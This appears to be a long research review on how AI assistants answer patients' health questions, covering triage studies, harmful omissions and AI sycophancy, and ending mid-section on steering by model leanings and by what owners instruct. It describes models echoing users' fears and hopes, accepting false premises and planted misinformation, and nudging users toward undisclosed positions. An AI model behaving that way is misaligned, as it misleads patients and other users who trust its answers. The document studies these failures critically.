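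Fraile Navarro, Magrabi and Coiera (2026), in *Evaluation format, not model capability, drives triage failure*, object to the prompt Ramaswamy and colleagues used. It told the tool to use only the information in the message and to choose one of four letters, even if it would normally ask a question first. Fraile Navarro and colleagues gave an asthma case to five other models. GPT-5.2 and two Gemini models chose emergency care in only 10 of 75 answers when they had to choose a letter, but recommended it in all 75 when they could answer in their own words. The other two, both Claude models, got every answer right in both formats.

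Across 17 scenarios, accuracy rose from 63.6% under exam conditions to 70.1% with messages written as a patient might write them. The exam format therefore explains some of the failures, but about three in ten answers were still wrong. The comparison is also limited because the researchers couldn't get access to ChatGPT Health and used AI models to write the scenarios and grade the free-text answers.

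They also tried the original prompts word for word. GPT-5.2 recommended emergency care every time in both cases, while Claude Opus 4.6 did so in only 7 of 16 answers about asthma and 9 of 16 about ketoacidosis. Which model fails therefore depends on small differences in wording. This makes 52% a poor estimate of what patients encounter, but that is little comfort to a patient who asks once and doesn't know how the model would have answered a different wording.

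ChatGPT's models have changed since that January test. In July an OpenAI executive said that, on the company's evaluations, the latest models correctly recommend emergency care more than 99% of the time and avoid recommending it unnecessarily 99% of the time, according to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI makes Health in ChatGPT widely available, moving deeper into consumer health*. Those figures concern emergencies, whereas a patient with an ALT of 68 needs help deciding whether to book a blood test or do nothing.

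### Advice with a step missing

An answer can contain no false statements and still omit something important. *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht et al., 2025) measured this with 100 cases based on real messages at Stanford, in which primary care doctors asked for a specialist's advice about a patient. Specialists and other physicians rated how much good or harm each of 4,249 possible actions would do, such as ordering a test or starting a drug. The researchers then checked which actions each AI recommended and which it left out.

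Depending on the model, 2.9% to 24.6% of cases contained an error that could lead to severe harm, and more than 80% of these errors were omissions. Doing nothing could lead to severe harm in 37% of cases, more than following any of the models. The scoring was strict and often counted a step as missing if the AI had implied it without stating it.

These numbers don't carry over directly to patients. The doctors' cases were harder than a question about one mildly raised enzyme, and they included clinical details that a patient wouldn't think to give. *No-Harm-Jury* (2026) reports that Draelos and colleagues tested Claude, Gemini, GPT-4o and a Llama model on 222 patient questions and found unsafe responses 5% to 13% of the time. Omissions are probably more dangerous for patients than for doctors, though, because a doctor may notice when a plan for raised ALT lacks the usual follow-up test, while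 a patient doesn't know to expect one.

Google's AI summaries had a similar fault. *Google removes some AI summaries after users' health put at risk*, the Irish Examiner's reprint of a January 2026 Guardian investigation, reports that a search for the normal range for liver blood tests returned a mass of numbers with little context and no allowance for age, sex, ethnicity or nationality. Vanessa Hebditch of the British Liver Trust, a charity, pointed out that the summaries included no warning that people with serious liver disease can have normal results. A patient could also find a range wider than her own laboratory's and conclude that the result marked in red was a mistake.

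Google removed the summaries for that search and one close variant, but The Guardian still got summaries by searching for "lft reference range" (LFT means liver function test). The charity had noticed the problem in early 2025 (British Liver Trust, 2026), so the faulty answers may have been online for about a year before Google acted. More than six in ten health charities have lost web traffic since AI health summaries appeared, according to the same statement. If the summaries caused the drop, they are drawing readers away from pages that could correct them. The Guardian's article describes particular bad answers but doesn't estimate how common they are.

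### When lay people do the asking

A model that scores well on its own may still fail to help the person using it. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, the largest such study described here. They gave 1,298 people in the UK invented medical scenarios, such as a student with a sudden, terrible headache, and asked them to respond as if they were at home. Participants chose what to do, on a five-point scale from looking after themselves to calling an ambulance, and named the conditions they had considered. The researchers randomly assigned them to use GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, or whatever they would normally use, which was mostly a search engine or their own knowledge.

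| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right action |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone, average | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using a model | under 34.5% | under 44.2% |

People using a model chose the right action about as often as the control group, but they were less likely to name a relevant condition. The control group's odds of naming one were 1.76 times theirs.

The transcripts show that information was lost in both directions between users and models. In 16 of 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the user's first message left out facts the model needed, and only seven of those users supplied more later. The models mentioned a relevant condition in roughly 66% to 73% of conversations, but users included one in their final answer about half as often. On average, a model suggested 2.2 conditions, about a third of them correct, and users were barely better than chance at picking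 the right ones.

This result fits poorly with the idea that uninformed people adopt whatever an assistant tells them, since many participants ignored or missed correct suggestions. But the scenarios involved common conditions, and some participants may have had their own ideas about headaches, whereas few people have any about ALT. Participants also weren't ill themselves, and they earned £2.25 each whatever they decided.

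None of the scenarios involved interpreting a lab report. A patient with a lab report can avoid part of the problem by pasting in the whole printout, which gives the assistant the exact number and range, but she can still forget to mention tablets she recently started. The models date from 2024, and newer ones would do better alone, but that may not be enough to help patients. When Bean and colleagues had an AI play the patient, it identified relevant conditions 61% of the time with the same assistants that real people had struggled to use. Even trained users pass over good advice. In a randomised experiment by Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 101 doctors wrote better plans with AI help but often left out appropriate steps that the AI had suggested.

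### False reassurance

Suppose the patient's new tablets are damaging her liver. She doesn't mention them, and the assistant replies that a mild rise in ALT is common and usually harmless, which is true for most people with an ALT of 68. She is relieved and keeps taking the tablets. If she had also suggested a harmless cause, such as the wine she drank at the weekend, the assistant might have been more inclined to agree.

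What happens next depends on the clinic. If her doctor writes the next day telling her to stop the tablets and repeat the test in two weeks, she has taken only one extra dose because of the assistant's mistake. If the clinic contacts patients only about results it considers urgent, she hears nothing. The silence seems to confirm what she read, so she has no reason to book a visit. At her next check-up, perhaps a year later, her ALT is several times higher.

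Fierce Healthcare, citing the New York Times, reports that a Florida man sued OpenAI in July 2026. He alleged that ChatGPT gave him "extremely dangerous medical recommendations" that delayed care for a life-threatening blood clot in his lung. An OpenAI executive responded that treating chatbots as the full explanation for people's medical decisions is an oversimplification.

### False alarm

Suppose the patient is healthy and went for a long run the day before her blood test. The assistant correctly lists hepatitis, cirrhosis and liver cancer among the possible causes of her result but doesn't say how unlikely they are in her case. She sleeps badly and phones the clinic the next morning. A nurse asks about exercise and books a repeat test, which comes back normal four weeks later.

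This mistake also does harm. The patient loses a night's sleep, the clinic takes an unnecessary call, and a more frightened person might have gone to an emergency department. Each extra test is another chance of a falsely abnormal result. The worst outcome would be if she stopped a medicine she needed without asking anyone. Unlike a reassured patient, though, a frightened one usually contacts people who can tell her that the assistant was wrong.

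The product from the start of the report shows how much this can matter. In an invented example, an assistant wrongly alarms 20% of users and wrongly reassures 5%, and all of them believe it. If 10% of the alarmed users and 70% of the reassured ones never get a correction, 2% of all users have a lasting false alarm and 3.5% have lasting false reassurance. False reassurance therefore leaves more people misinformed, even though it occurs a quarter as often.

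False alarms were the more common mistake in the ChatGPT Health test. Of the 480 answers with a single right level of urgency, 119 were too urgent and 43 were not urgent enough, though a different mix of scenarios would have changed the balance. A developer might accept many false alarms to avoid one missed emergency, particularly if it fears lawsuits. Bean and colleagues say companies may make assistants so cautious that they flood clinics with unnecessary visits. In their trial, however, people who used AI did not rate the scenarios as significantly more serious than the control group did.

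### What the patient gains

The strongest reason to let the patient ask an assistant is that she would otherwise have only the abbreviation, number and colour the clinic sent her. An assistant can tell her in plain words what ALT is, that 68 is only a little above the range, and that she should see her doctor within a few weeks. ChatGPT Health recommended that timing almost every time in the liver scenario. A patient who would have lain awake until morning, or never looked up the abbreviation, is better off with that answer.

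Some users can't easily check an assistant's answer with a doctor, even the next day. In the KFF poll, 19% of people who used AI for health said a major reason was that they couldn't afford to see a provider, and 18% said a major reason was that they had no regular provider or couldn't get an appointment. Among users under 30, 38% gave the latter reason. A Gallup survey of more than 5,500 adults, reported by HealthDay (2026), found that 27% of recent users hadn't wanted to pay for a doctor's visit and 14% had been unable to. For people in this position, an assistant that is right most of the time may be much better than no help, even if it is a poor substitute for a doctor.

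It is harder to establish whether an explanation makes people less anxious. Some patients worry more after seeing an abnormal result, and learning that mildly raised values are common might help them. KFF found that 92% of people who asked AI about their physical health were at least somewhat satisfied with the answers, but only 19% were very satisfied. Satisfaction is weak evidence of benefit, because patients can also be satisfied with false reassurance.

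AI assistants probably also help patients prepare for appointments. More than half of the people in the Gallup survey said they used AI to supplement their care, before or after seeing a doctor. If an assistant asks a patient about new medicines, alcohol and earlier results, she can write down her answers and bring them to her doctor, who will ask roughly the same questions. One early user told OpenAI that ChatGPT had turned a scattered medical history into a clear timeline and summaries to share with a physical therapist.

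In another of OpenAI's stories, a woman in San Francisco asked ChatGPT about her mother in Indonesia, who had suddenly lost vision. The family blamed fatigue. ChatGPT warned of dangerously high blood pressure and a possible stroke. A reading confirmed that the mother's blood pressure was high, and she went to hospital. OpenAI chose this case for a report that promotes its product, so it doesn't show how often such cases occur. But the woman did have a competing source, her own family, and was better off because ChatGPT's warning outweighed their explanation.

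Giving people their records without an explanation has shown no clear benefit. *Patient and Health Care Provider Perspectives on Patient Access to Test Results* cites a review of ten randomised trials that found the effects of patient portals uncertain compared with usual care. Adding explanations might help, but in the trial by Bean and colleagues, people using AI did no better than people using a search engine.

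### When the doctor's message comes a day later

With most lab results, unlike many other questions, the professional who ordered the test will eventually look at the result, so the assistant's answer goes uncontested for a night or a few days. Under the weighting rule, the order of the two answers doesn't affect what the patient ends up believing. Suppose the doctor's estimate of how long the patient can wait has a precision of 4, compared with 1 for the assistant's, because the doctor knows her history. The patient should give the doctor's estimate 78% of the weight, even though she read the assistant's first. If she overrates the assistant's precision tenfold, the doctor's share drops to 28%.

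The delay before the doctor comments matters more for what the patient does in the meantime. She can stop taking a tablet or decide not to call the clinic.

A doctor's message competes with an assistant's explanation only if it addresses the same point. Judith Miller's doctor reassured her about her tests overall but didn't mention the two odd values, so she had nothing to compare with Claude's explanation of them until the doctor ordered a repeat test. When a busy clinician sends one line, it may leave most of an assistant's four-paragraph explanation unchallenged, including any errors.

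Many people who ask an AI about their health don't consult a doctor afterward. In a KFF poll, 58% of those who had asked an AI about their physical health said they later followed up with a doctor or other provider. Follow-up was less common among adults under 30, of whom 36% had asked an AI about their physical health and 21% had asked and not followed up, which is well over half of those who asked. Some of them didn't need a doctor, and the poll didn't separate lab results from other questions. Someone who buys her own blood test has no ordering doctor to write to her the next day.

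The doctor may also have consulted an AI. Two-thirds of American physicians used AI for at least one task in 2024, according to a survey that OpenAI cites, though only 12% used it to help with diagnosis. If the patient's assistant and the doctor's assistant missed the same thing, the doctor's message would seem to confirm the mistake. A doctor who asks about the patient's tablets before answering is a much better check, because the patient's assistant had no information about them.

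## Sycophancy when the user has no settled view

An assistant can be sycophantic even to a patient who doesn't know what the liver enzyme ALT is, because even a short message can suggest which answer she hopes for or expects. Researchers usually study sycophancy by telling a model an opinion, such as a political view or a wrong answer to a quiz question, whereas this patient has no opinion about liver enzymes.

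### What an assistant can echo

Her wording may reveal hope or fear. She might report an ALT of 68 and add "Please tell me this isn't serious" or "I'm terrified this is cancer", but the chance of serious disease is the same either way. Models respond strongly to stated preferences. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) had GPT-5.4-mini assess arguments, mathematical work and poems, with and without a remark from the user. Excluding ties, the remark made its feedback more positive in 94.7% of cases when the user claimed to really like the work, and in 2.2% when the user claimed to really dislike it.

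A question can also contain a false presupposition. Someone who asks "Which of my vitamins caused this?" assumes that a vitamin did, and an assistant that names the most likely one accepts that assumption. Naveed and Fain found that, across more than 8,000 prompts about personal situations and opinions, GPT-5.4-mini accepted the user's framing without questioning it about 50% of the time. That fell to 20% when they instructed it to put accuracy ahead of agreement. *When Helpfulness Backfires* found that models went along with illogical medical requests even when they had enough medical knowledge to recognise the flaw.

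A user might guess in passing that the wine she drank at the weekend is to blame for a problem. She may hardly believe it, but in writing it looks much like a firm opinion. Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, cite tests of seven model families in which simple statements such as "I believe the answer is X" led models to agree with wrong answers 63.7% of the time on average.

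Even a neutral question can come with cues if the assistant remembers earlier conversations. An assistant that recalls a user's enthusiasm for herbal remedies could infer that she would rather not hear a herbal product blamed. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025) reports the effect described in its title, but its user study asked people how closely a chatbot's answers matched their political views, so it provides little evidence of how remembered details affect answers about blood tests.

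### What an echo does to the evidence

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10% of people with a result like the patient's have a serious disease. The assistant gives an alarming answer to 90% of people who have the disease and a reassuring answer to 90% of those who don't. An alarming answer is therefore nine times as likely if she is ill as if she is not (a likelihood ratio of 0.90/0.10 = 9). Her odds of disease start at 1 to 9. Multiplying them by 9 gives even odds, so an alarming answer should raise her estimate from 10% to 50%.

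Now suppose that the assistant simply echoes a frightened user's fear 40% of the time, and answers as before the other 60%. The likelihood ratio of an alarming answer becomes

$$\frac{0.4+0.6\times0.9}{0.4+0.6\times0.1}=\frac{0.94}{0.46}\approx2.$$

The same alarming answer should now raise her estimate only to about 18.5%. If she doesn't know about the echo, she still multiplies her odds by 9 and ends up at 50%.

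The opposite case is a user who hopes to hear that nothing is wrong. If the assistant never echoes her hope, a reassuring answer should lower her estimate of the chance that she is ill from 10% to 1.2%. If it echoes her hope 40% of the time, the same answer should lower her estimate only to 5.2%. If she doesn't account for the echoing, her risk is about four times what she believes. The table shows what would happen to 1,000 users of each kind, 100 of whom are ill.

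| Users and answer | Ill users who get it | Healthy users who get it | Share of recipients who are ill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frightened, alarming answer, no echo | 90 | 90 | 50% |
| Frightened, alarming answer, 40% echo | 94 | 414 | 18.5% |
| Hopeful, reassuring answer, no echo | 10 | 810 | 1.2% |
| Hopeful, reassuring answer, 40% echo | 46 | 846 | 5.2% |

Echoing users' fears and hopes produces 324 more false alarms among the frightened users and 36 more cases of false reassurance among the hopeful ones. The 36 cases of false reassurance may still be worse, because they are less likely to be corrected.

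An answer that goes against the cue keeps its full value as evidence. If a frightened user gets a reassuring answer, the assistant can't have been echoing her, so the answer should divide her odds by 9 as before. A user who knew how often the assistant echoed people could therefore discount only the answers that matched her mood. The patient doesn't know this rate, so she can't tell how likely the answer is to merely echo her fear.

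### Training on approval

Developers train assistants partly on human ratings. People compare or score answers, a second model learns to predict their ratings, and the developer adjusts the assistant to produce answers with higher predicted ratings. If people prefer answers that agree with them, this process rewards agreement, even with mistakes. Earlier research found that preference both in human raters and in the models that predict their ratings, according to Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*

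OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 because it had made the model too sycophantic. *Invisible Saboteurs* (Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues, 2025) reports that the company blamed a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Such ratings are probably least informative when users know too little about the subject to tell whether an answer is right.

In an experiment by Naveed and Fain, 200 Americans discussed policy questions with different versions of GPT-5.4-mini. On average, they rated their trust in the ordinary version at 4.26 out of 5 and their trust in a version told to put accuracy first at 3.73. Yet in a separate test, in which a simulated user kept arguing for wrong answers, the accuracy-first version ended with 81.9% of its answers correct and the ordinary version with 59.6%. It isn't clear whether people disliked the disagreement itself or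 the way the model expressed it.

However, users don't seem to want unlimited agreement. Naveed and Fain also tested two deliberately sycophantic versions, and neither got significantly better ratings than the ordinary one. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) found that people considered a more sycophantic chatbot slightly less useful than an ordinary one. Conlon and Schwardmann also tested 102 other models and found no trend toward greater sycophancy since 2024.

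### Warmth costs accuracy even without a belief to confirm

In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) had GPT-4o make 3,667 chatbot replies from real conversations warmer without changing their content. They trained five models on the rewritten replies and compared each with its original version on questions with checkable answers, covering medicine, trivia, common misconceptions and conspiracy theories.

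| What the user added to the question | Extra errors by the warm models (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 7.4 |
| An expression of sadness | 11.9 |
| A wrong belief | 11.0 |
| A wrong belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

The warm models' error rate was 8.6 points higher on medical questions with nothing added, even though users had stated no belief for the models to agree with. When users expressed sadness, still without stating a belief, the gap widened by 60%. This is the study's most relevant result for the patient, who may have feelings about her test but no opinion. It shows that sad users got more wrong answers, but not that they got the answers they hoped for. Happiness and anger made no clear difference, and the researchers did not test fear. The gap narrowed to 5.2 points when users expressed deference toward the model, as an uninformed person might.

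The researchers also trained three of the models on blunt, unemotional versions of the same replies. These models' error rates ranged from 3 points higher than the original models' to 13 points lower, so the extra training alone doesn't explain the warm models' errors. Instructing a model to be warm, without retraining it, had smaller and less consistent effects. The five models are no longer current, and companies may train their own models in ways that better preserve accuracy.

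### Agreeing with a claim the user doesn't hold

Shapira and colleagues propose that models adopt a user's false factual claim because they revise their answers in response to all kinds of information in the prompt, and they give too much weight to the user's claim. This explanation matters for users who have no preference between two answers, because they would be fairly safe if sycophancy were only a way to win approval.

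To test this, they gave four recent models multiple-choice questions that the models had answered correctly, and added a sentence supporting a plausible wrong answer. The models adopted the wrong answer far more often when the sentence attributed it to an apparently credible source, such as an expert or a lookup tool, than when the user suggested it. They also followed a source more often when the prompt described it as having a better track record. Telling a model that an independent grader, not the user, would see its answer made little difference. The models still followed an unsupported claim somewhat more often when it came from the user than when it came from a neutral third party.

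A claim can therefore influence the assistant even if the patient doesn't believe it. She might paste in a shop's description of a supplement that "supports healthy liver enzymes", or mention that a neighbour who used to be a nurse blames the wine. She has no view on either claim, but the assistant may lean toward whichever one she mentions.

A study in The Lancet Digital Health found a similar weakness with medical text. Mount Sinai's *Can Medical AI Lie?*, from the institution that led the work, describes how researchers inserted one made-up recommendation into each of a set of real hospital discharge summaries. They also used health myths from Reddit and 300 short cases written by doctors. One altered summary advised patients with bleeding from an inflamed oesophagus to drink cold milk, and several models accepted this as ordinary guidance. False claims in discharge notes misled the models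 more often than those in social media conversations, according to Reuters' *Medical misinformation more likely to fool AI if source appears legitimate* (2026). (Mount Sinai counts nine models, and Reuters 20.)

A discharge note is usually more reliable than a Reddit post, so some of this difference is sensible. The researchers planted the errors, so the results don't show how often real notes contain them. But if a patient pastes in a note with a mistake and the assistant repeats it, she seems to have two sources that agree, although the assistant has only copied the first.

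### Certainty among people who start without a view

Agreement can make a person more confident without a single false statement. In the model by Batista and Griffiths, a user sees some evidence $d_0$, forms a guess $h^*$ and tells it to the assistant. An unbiased assistant would reply with an example $d_1$ drawn from the world as it is. A sycophantic one replies with an example of what the world would look like if $h^*$ were true. The user takes it for an unbiased example and updates by Bayes' theorem. If users' guesses are spread in proportion to how plausible each hypothesis $h$ is given $d_0$, then on average their beliefs don't move at all:

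$$\mathbb{E}\left[p(h\mid d_0,d_1)\right]=p(h\mid d_0).$$

Each user still grows more confident in her own guess as she sees more examples. If the patient suggests wine, the assistant could tell her several true things about alcohol and ALT. She would become more confident that wine was to blame, but would learn nothing about whether her new tablets might be the cause.

Batista and Griffiths tested the idea on 557 people with a puzzle nobody could have had a prior opinion about. Participants saw the numbers 2, 4, 6 and tried to work out the rule behind them, which was that all three numbers are even. In each of three rounds, they guessed the rule and rated their confidence from 0 to 100. An AI gave them a new sequence before the second and third rounds.

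| How the AI chose its sequences | Found the rule | Average change in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chatbot, no special instructions | 5.9% | +5.4 |
| To fit the participant's guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| To contradict the participant's guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| At random from sequences that obey the rule | 29.5% | −56.8 |

Participants who used the ordinary chatbot did about as badly as those whose chatbot deliberately confirmed their guesses. But their confidence rose only slightly, and most of the difference in confidence between them and the random-sequence group arose because people in the random group lost confidence in wrong guesses. About 16% of the random group also left without giving a final rating. In a fifth group, a chatbot praised participants' thinking, and 11.8% found the rule, so the choice of examples may matter more than flattery. Participants also had to state a guess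 in every round, which gave the chatbot more to confirm than it would get from a patient who only asks what ALT means.

In *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026) simulated a user who starts out 50% confident in each of two hypotheses, one true and one false. In each round she voices one of them, with a probability equal to her current belief in it, so her first remark is equally likely to favor either. A sycophantic chatbot then replies with whatever evidence best supports her remark, true or invented. She takes the reply for an honest report, and each one multiplies her odds on the hypothesis it supports by 1.5. Moving her from 50% to more than 99% would take a net twelve replies on one side.

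The researchers simulated 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds at each level of sycophancy. When every reply was sycophantic, half the users became at least 99% sure of the false hypothesis, because the conversation had amplified their first random remark. Limiting the chatbot to true facts made this less common but did not prevent it, since it could still choose which facts to mention. The danger is much smaller for a patient who asks one question, because a single sycophantic reply would raise her confidence only from 50% to 60%.

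Bo and colleagues studied 24 real beginners, students who each used two chatbots to fix faulty machine-learning programs. One chatbot endorsed their misconceptions and the other corrected them. The researchers designed the two to behave alike when a student's message contained no misconception. With the sycophantic chatbot, students corrected fewer of their mistaken beliefs and performed worse. Unhelpful overreliance made up 47.4% of their interactions with it, compared with 3% with the other chatbot. Yet 71% noticed no difference, and students rated the two as equally helpful and reliable. The study is small, and both chatbots worked from an analysis of the student's errors that ordinary assistants wouldn't have. Still, it suggests that beginners are vulnerable to sycophancy as soon as they offer a guess, and that they may not notice it.

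### Certainty among people who already lean one way

Most experiments on sycophancy involve people who already have an opinion. In *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots* (2026), only 4 of 83 participants began neutral. The share who changed their opinion was 59% with a chatbot that always disagreed and 33% with one that always agreed, though that difference could be due to chance.

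The results on certainty are mixed for people who already have views. Batista and Griffiths cite a study by Rathje and colleagues in which short conversations with sycophantic AI made people's attitudes more extreme and more certain. Conlon and Schwardmann point out that standard models had no effect on political attitudes in that study, though some versions made deliberately sycophantic or disagreeable did. In Naveed and Fain's policy discussions, participants' confidence rose by an average of about 0.4 points on a five-point scale, with no significant difference between versions of the model. Confidence fell in 13.9% of discussions with the accuracy-first version and in 3.6% of those with the ordinary one. An agreeable assistant may therefore affect certainty mainly by failing to raise doubts.

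The largest experiment found that sycophantic advice can moderate people's choices. Conlon and Schwardmann gave 1,500 Americans decisions from a set of 30, such as how to invest money or how much to give to a stranger. Participants indicated which way they were leaning, and then some discussed the decision with an AI. In the ordinary version, 62% of the considerations the AI raised supported the participant's leaning. Even so, people who leaned in opposite directions ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer together than they would have without the chat. Their accuracy on tasks with a correct answer also improved by 0.12 standard deviations. When a more sycophantic version raised 77% supporting considerations, the two groups ended up about as far apart as they would have without the chat.

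Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that people expect some flattery and discount it, like a user who knows about the 40% echo and revises her estimate to 18.5% instead of 50%. Consistent with this, people who used AI at least weekly moderated their choices more than less frequent users. Some tasks were probably unfamiliar, so a participant's leaning may have been little more than a first impression. But participants had read a full description of the problem and answered comprehension questions, so they could weigh the arguments on both sides. The patient, by contrast, has only a number and a red line, and she may not know that an important consideration is missing.

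Sycophancy might also change what people ask for. *LLMs as Oracles* (Cheng, Lam and colleagues, 2026) reports data from 1,015 people in a long-term study, in which those who had used sycophantic or biased models asked AI more often to make personal judgments for them. If the same happens with medical questions, more people will ask for a verdict, and fewer will ask about the possible causes and how likely each one is.

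### When the user's words are evidence

An assistant that ignored everything the patient said about herself would be worse than a sycophantic one, because it needs her account of her medicines, symptoms and drinking to interpret an ALT of 68.

Her fear may itself be evidence of illness. The worked example assumed that ill and healthy users were equally likely to be frightened. Suppose instead that 60% of people with serious disease are frightened, because they have felt unwell for weeks, and only 20% of the others are. Fear then has a likelihood ratio of 3, and the assistant should raise its estimate from 10% to 25% before considering anything else. It should not give an alarming answer 40% of the time regardless of the other facts. The patient can also make a mistake by counting the same evidence twice, if she has already allowed for feeling unwell in her own estimate and the assistant gives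 an alarming answer only because she sounded afraid.

Making a model less responsive to users can also make it less responsive to good evidence. Shapira and colleagues tested suggestions that were correct half the time. Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's suggestion in 21% of cases, and Claude Sonnet 5 in 78%. Opus appears much less sycophantic, but it followed apparently trustworthy sources only 27% of the time, compared with 98% for Sonnet, and so missed many corrections.

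In two smaller models, the researchers set to zero 1,000 of the billions of learned numbers that determine the models' answers, using only examples of sycophancy to choose which ones. The models became less sycophantic and kept most of their other abilities, but they also accepted fewer valid corrections from credible sources. This did not consistently reduce excessive praise or emotional validation. Stopping an assistant from adopting the patient's guess about the wine may therefore make it less responsive to a correct note from her doctor, and it may still echo her fear.

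## Steering by the model's own leanings and its owner's instructions

Unlike a sycophantic assistant, which shifts its answer toward the user's view, one that steers moves the user toward a position she never suggested. Suppose the patient asks whether to repeat her liver test in two weeks or in three months, and doctors disagree. The assistant might recommend two weeks because training left it with a cautious tendency, because its owner told it to favour early tests, or because a laboratory pays the owner for referrals. She would read the same sentence in each case. The owner can delete an instruction in an afternoon but would lose money by ending the referral deal, and a tendency left by training may last until the next model.

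### Leanings left by training

In *Advising or Convincing?*, Pradhan, Fore and colleagues (2026) asked six models 220 contested questions, each with two opposing answers, to find leanings that come from the model itself. The set had 50 questions each on public policy, moral dilemmas, social conventions and software choices, and 20 on how far to trust AI.

The researchers asked each model, six times per question, which side it would choose if it had to. They treated its usual choice as its position, without claiming that the model believes it. Then, in fresh conversations, a simulated user leaned toward one answer and asked for help thinking the question through. In the "hypothetical" version, someone had put the question to the user, while in the "advice" version the user had to make the decision herself. Two other AI models scored each reply from −4 to +4, with positive scores for replies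 that backed the tested model's choice.

Let $s_{\text{with}}$ be the score when the user leans toward the model's choice, and $s_{\text{against}}$ the score when she leans the other way. The study's two measures are

$$\text{own influence}=\frac{s_{\text{with}}+s_{\text{against}}}{2},\qquad \text{ask influence}=\frac{s_{\text{with}}-s_{\text{against}}}{2}.$$

Suppose a model's choice is to repeat the blood test in two weeks. If its reply scores +3 for a user who wants the retest and +1 for a user who would rather wait, its own influence is 2 and its ask influence is 1. A model that backs whatever the user says would score +4 and −4 for these two users, giving an own influence of 0 and an ask influence of 4. A model that never takes a side has 0 for both kinds of influence.

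When the researchers asked for the strongest argument for a given side, all six models argued either side almost equally well, with an average ask influence of 3.87. The models differed much more when a user wanted help. The table shows the hypothetical version of the policy questions. Adding and subtracting the two measures gives the average reply to each kind of user.

| Model | Own influence | Ask influence | Reply to a user who agrees with the model | Reply to a user who disagrees | No verdict |
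|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.6 | 1.52 | 1.41 | +2.93 | +0.11 | 3% |
| Ministral 14B | 0.30 | 3.04 | +3.34 | −2.74 | 25% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.25 | 2.84 | +3.09 | −2.59 | 13% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.19 | 2.75 | +2.94 | −2.56 | 5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.31 | 0.67 | +0.98 | −0.36 | 89% |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 0.04 | 0.64 | +0.68 | −0.60 | 88% |

Ministral, Qwen and GPT mostly amplified the user's opinion, while Grok often overrode it. When asked about cancelling student debt, Grok began all six replies with "No", whichever way the user leaned. Claude and Muse usually gave no verdict, but when forced to choose, Muse took a strong position on 73% of the policy questions and Claude on 4%.

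The models pushed their own side least on politics. Every model pushed more than four times as hard on the moral dilemmas.

Across all five subjects, hypothetical replies one-sidedly criticised the user's position 46% of the time when that position conflicted with the model's choice, and 16% of the time when it matched. In 85% of the critical replies, the model never stated a view as its own. Claude was critical most often, in 54% of its replies, but it disclosed a view in 42% of those. Muse was critical in 19% of its replies and disclosed a view in none of them. Disclosure rose from 8% to 15% of all replies when the user had to make the decision herself.

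One-sided criticism is not always steering, because some of the questions have a fairly clear answer, such as whether to stand in the aisle while a plane is still taxiing, or whether an executive should use a competitor's confidential information. A good human adviser would also criticise the weaker position more often. The gap between 46% and 16% therefore probably overstates how much the models push mere preferences. But this can't be the whole explanation, because the models chose different sides on some questions, and they can't all have chosen the better-supported one.

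Three of the models have publicly available weights, so Pradhan and colleagues could also examine their internal activity. A simple classifier trained on that activity predicted which side Ministral would choose on policy questions with 88% accuracy, against a baseline of 53%, even though Ministral's replies almost always followed the user. The researchers then shifted the activity away from each model's choice. Qwen's average reply went from +1.29 to −1.76, and Ministral's also changed sides, but Muse's barely moved. The same shift had almost no effect when the models were arguing a side on request, so a model's leaning can affect its advice without much affecting the essays it writes to order.

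Every simulated user who asked for help had stated a leaning, but the patient has not. If a model's reply to someone like her fell halfway between its replies to users leaning each way, it would tilt toward the model's choice by the amount of the model's own influence. On policy questions, that is 1.5 points for Grok and at most 0.3 for the other models. The study doesn't test whether the reply would fall halfway. With no opinion to follow, a compliant model might give a balanced answer or fall back on its own choice. When the researchers made the models choose, the average strength of their policy positions ranged from 2.0 to 3.4. So a model that would have followed the patient's opinion if she had stated one may give her a firm recommendation when she says "just tell me which," though she would at least know she had asked for it.

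The study also used a single English wording for each kind of request, and no human raters checked the AI models' scores.

### Advice about changing religion

A similar pattern appears when people ask about changing faiths. In *When AI Takes Sides on Questions of Faith*, Israelsen, Carty and colleagues (2026) posed as a lifelong member of one group who felt drawn to another, and asked 20 models for their thoughts. They tested each of the 182 possible changes between 14 groups, including atheists and agnostics, and collected 3,640 replies. GPT-5.4 scored each reply from 1 (strongly discouraging) to 7 (strongly encouraging), and its scores agreed closely with those of six human raters on a sample of 28 replies.

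None of the 20 models treated the groups alike. A model that did would encourage a Catholic to become a Buddhist about as much as it encouraged a Buddhist to become a Catholic. On average, the models favoured joining over leaving most strongly for Catholics, Bahá'ís and Sikhs, and leaving over joining for Jehovah's Witnesses, atheists and agnostics.

The models disagreed widely, which the averages don't show. Buddhism came out close to even because Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6 favoured it while Grok 4.20, GPT-5.4 and two Chinese models disfavoured it. A person with doubts may therefore get different advice depending on which app she uses. Israelsen and colleagues suspect that much of this variation comes from the companies' later training, because models trained only on similar internet text would probably differ less.

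Unequal treatment may still be justified. Some religions don't accept new members, and some are hard to leave. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 told a Jewish user that former Jehovah's Witnesses report serious psychological harm from leaving, it was discouraging her, but she may have needed to know it. The researchers take no position on which differences are fair, and they did not measure whether anyone's decision changed. Most of them work at Brigham Young University, which belongs to the Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints, one of the 14 groups in the test.

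Someone considering a conversion often hears strong opinions from relatives and clergy, but a person who has told nobody about her doubts may hear only the assistant's.

### Instructions from the owner

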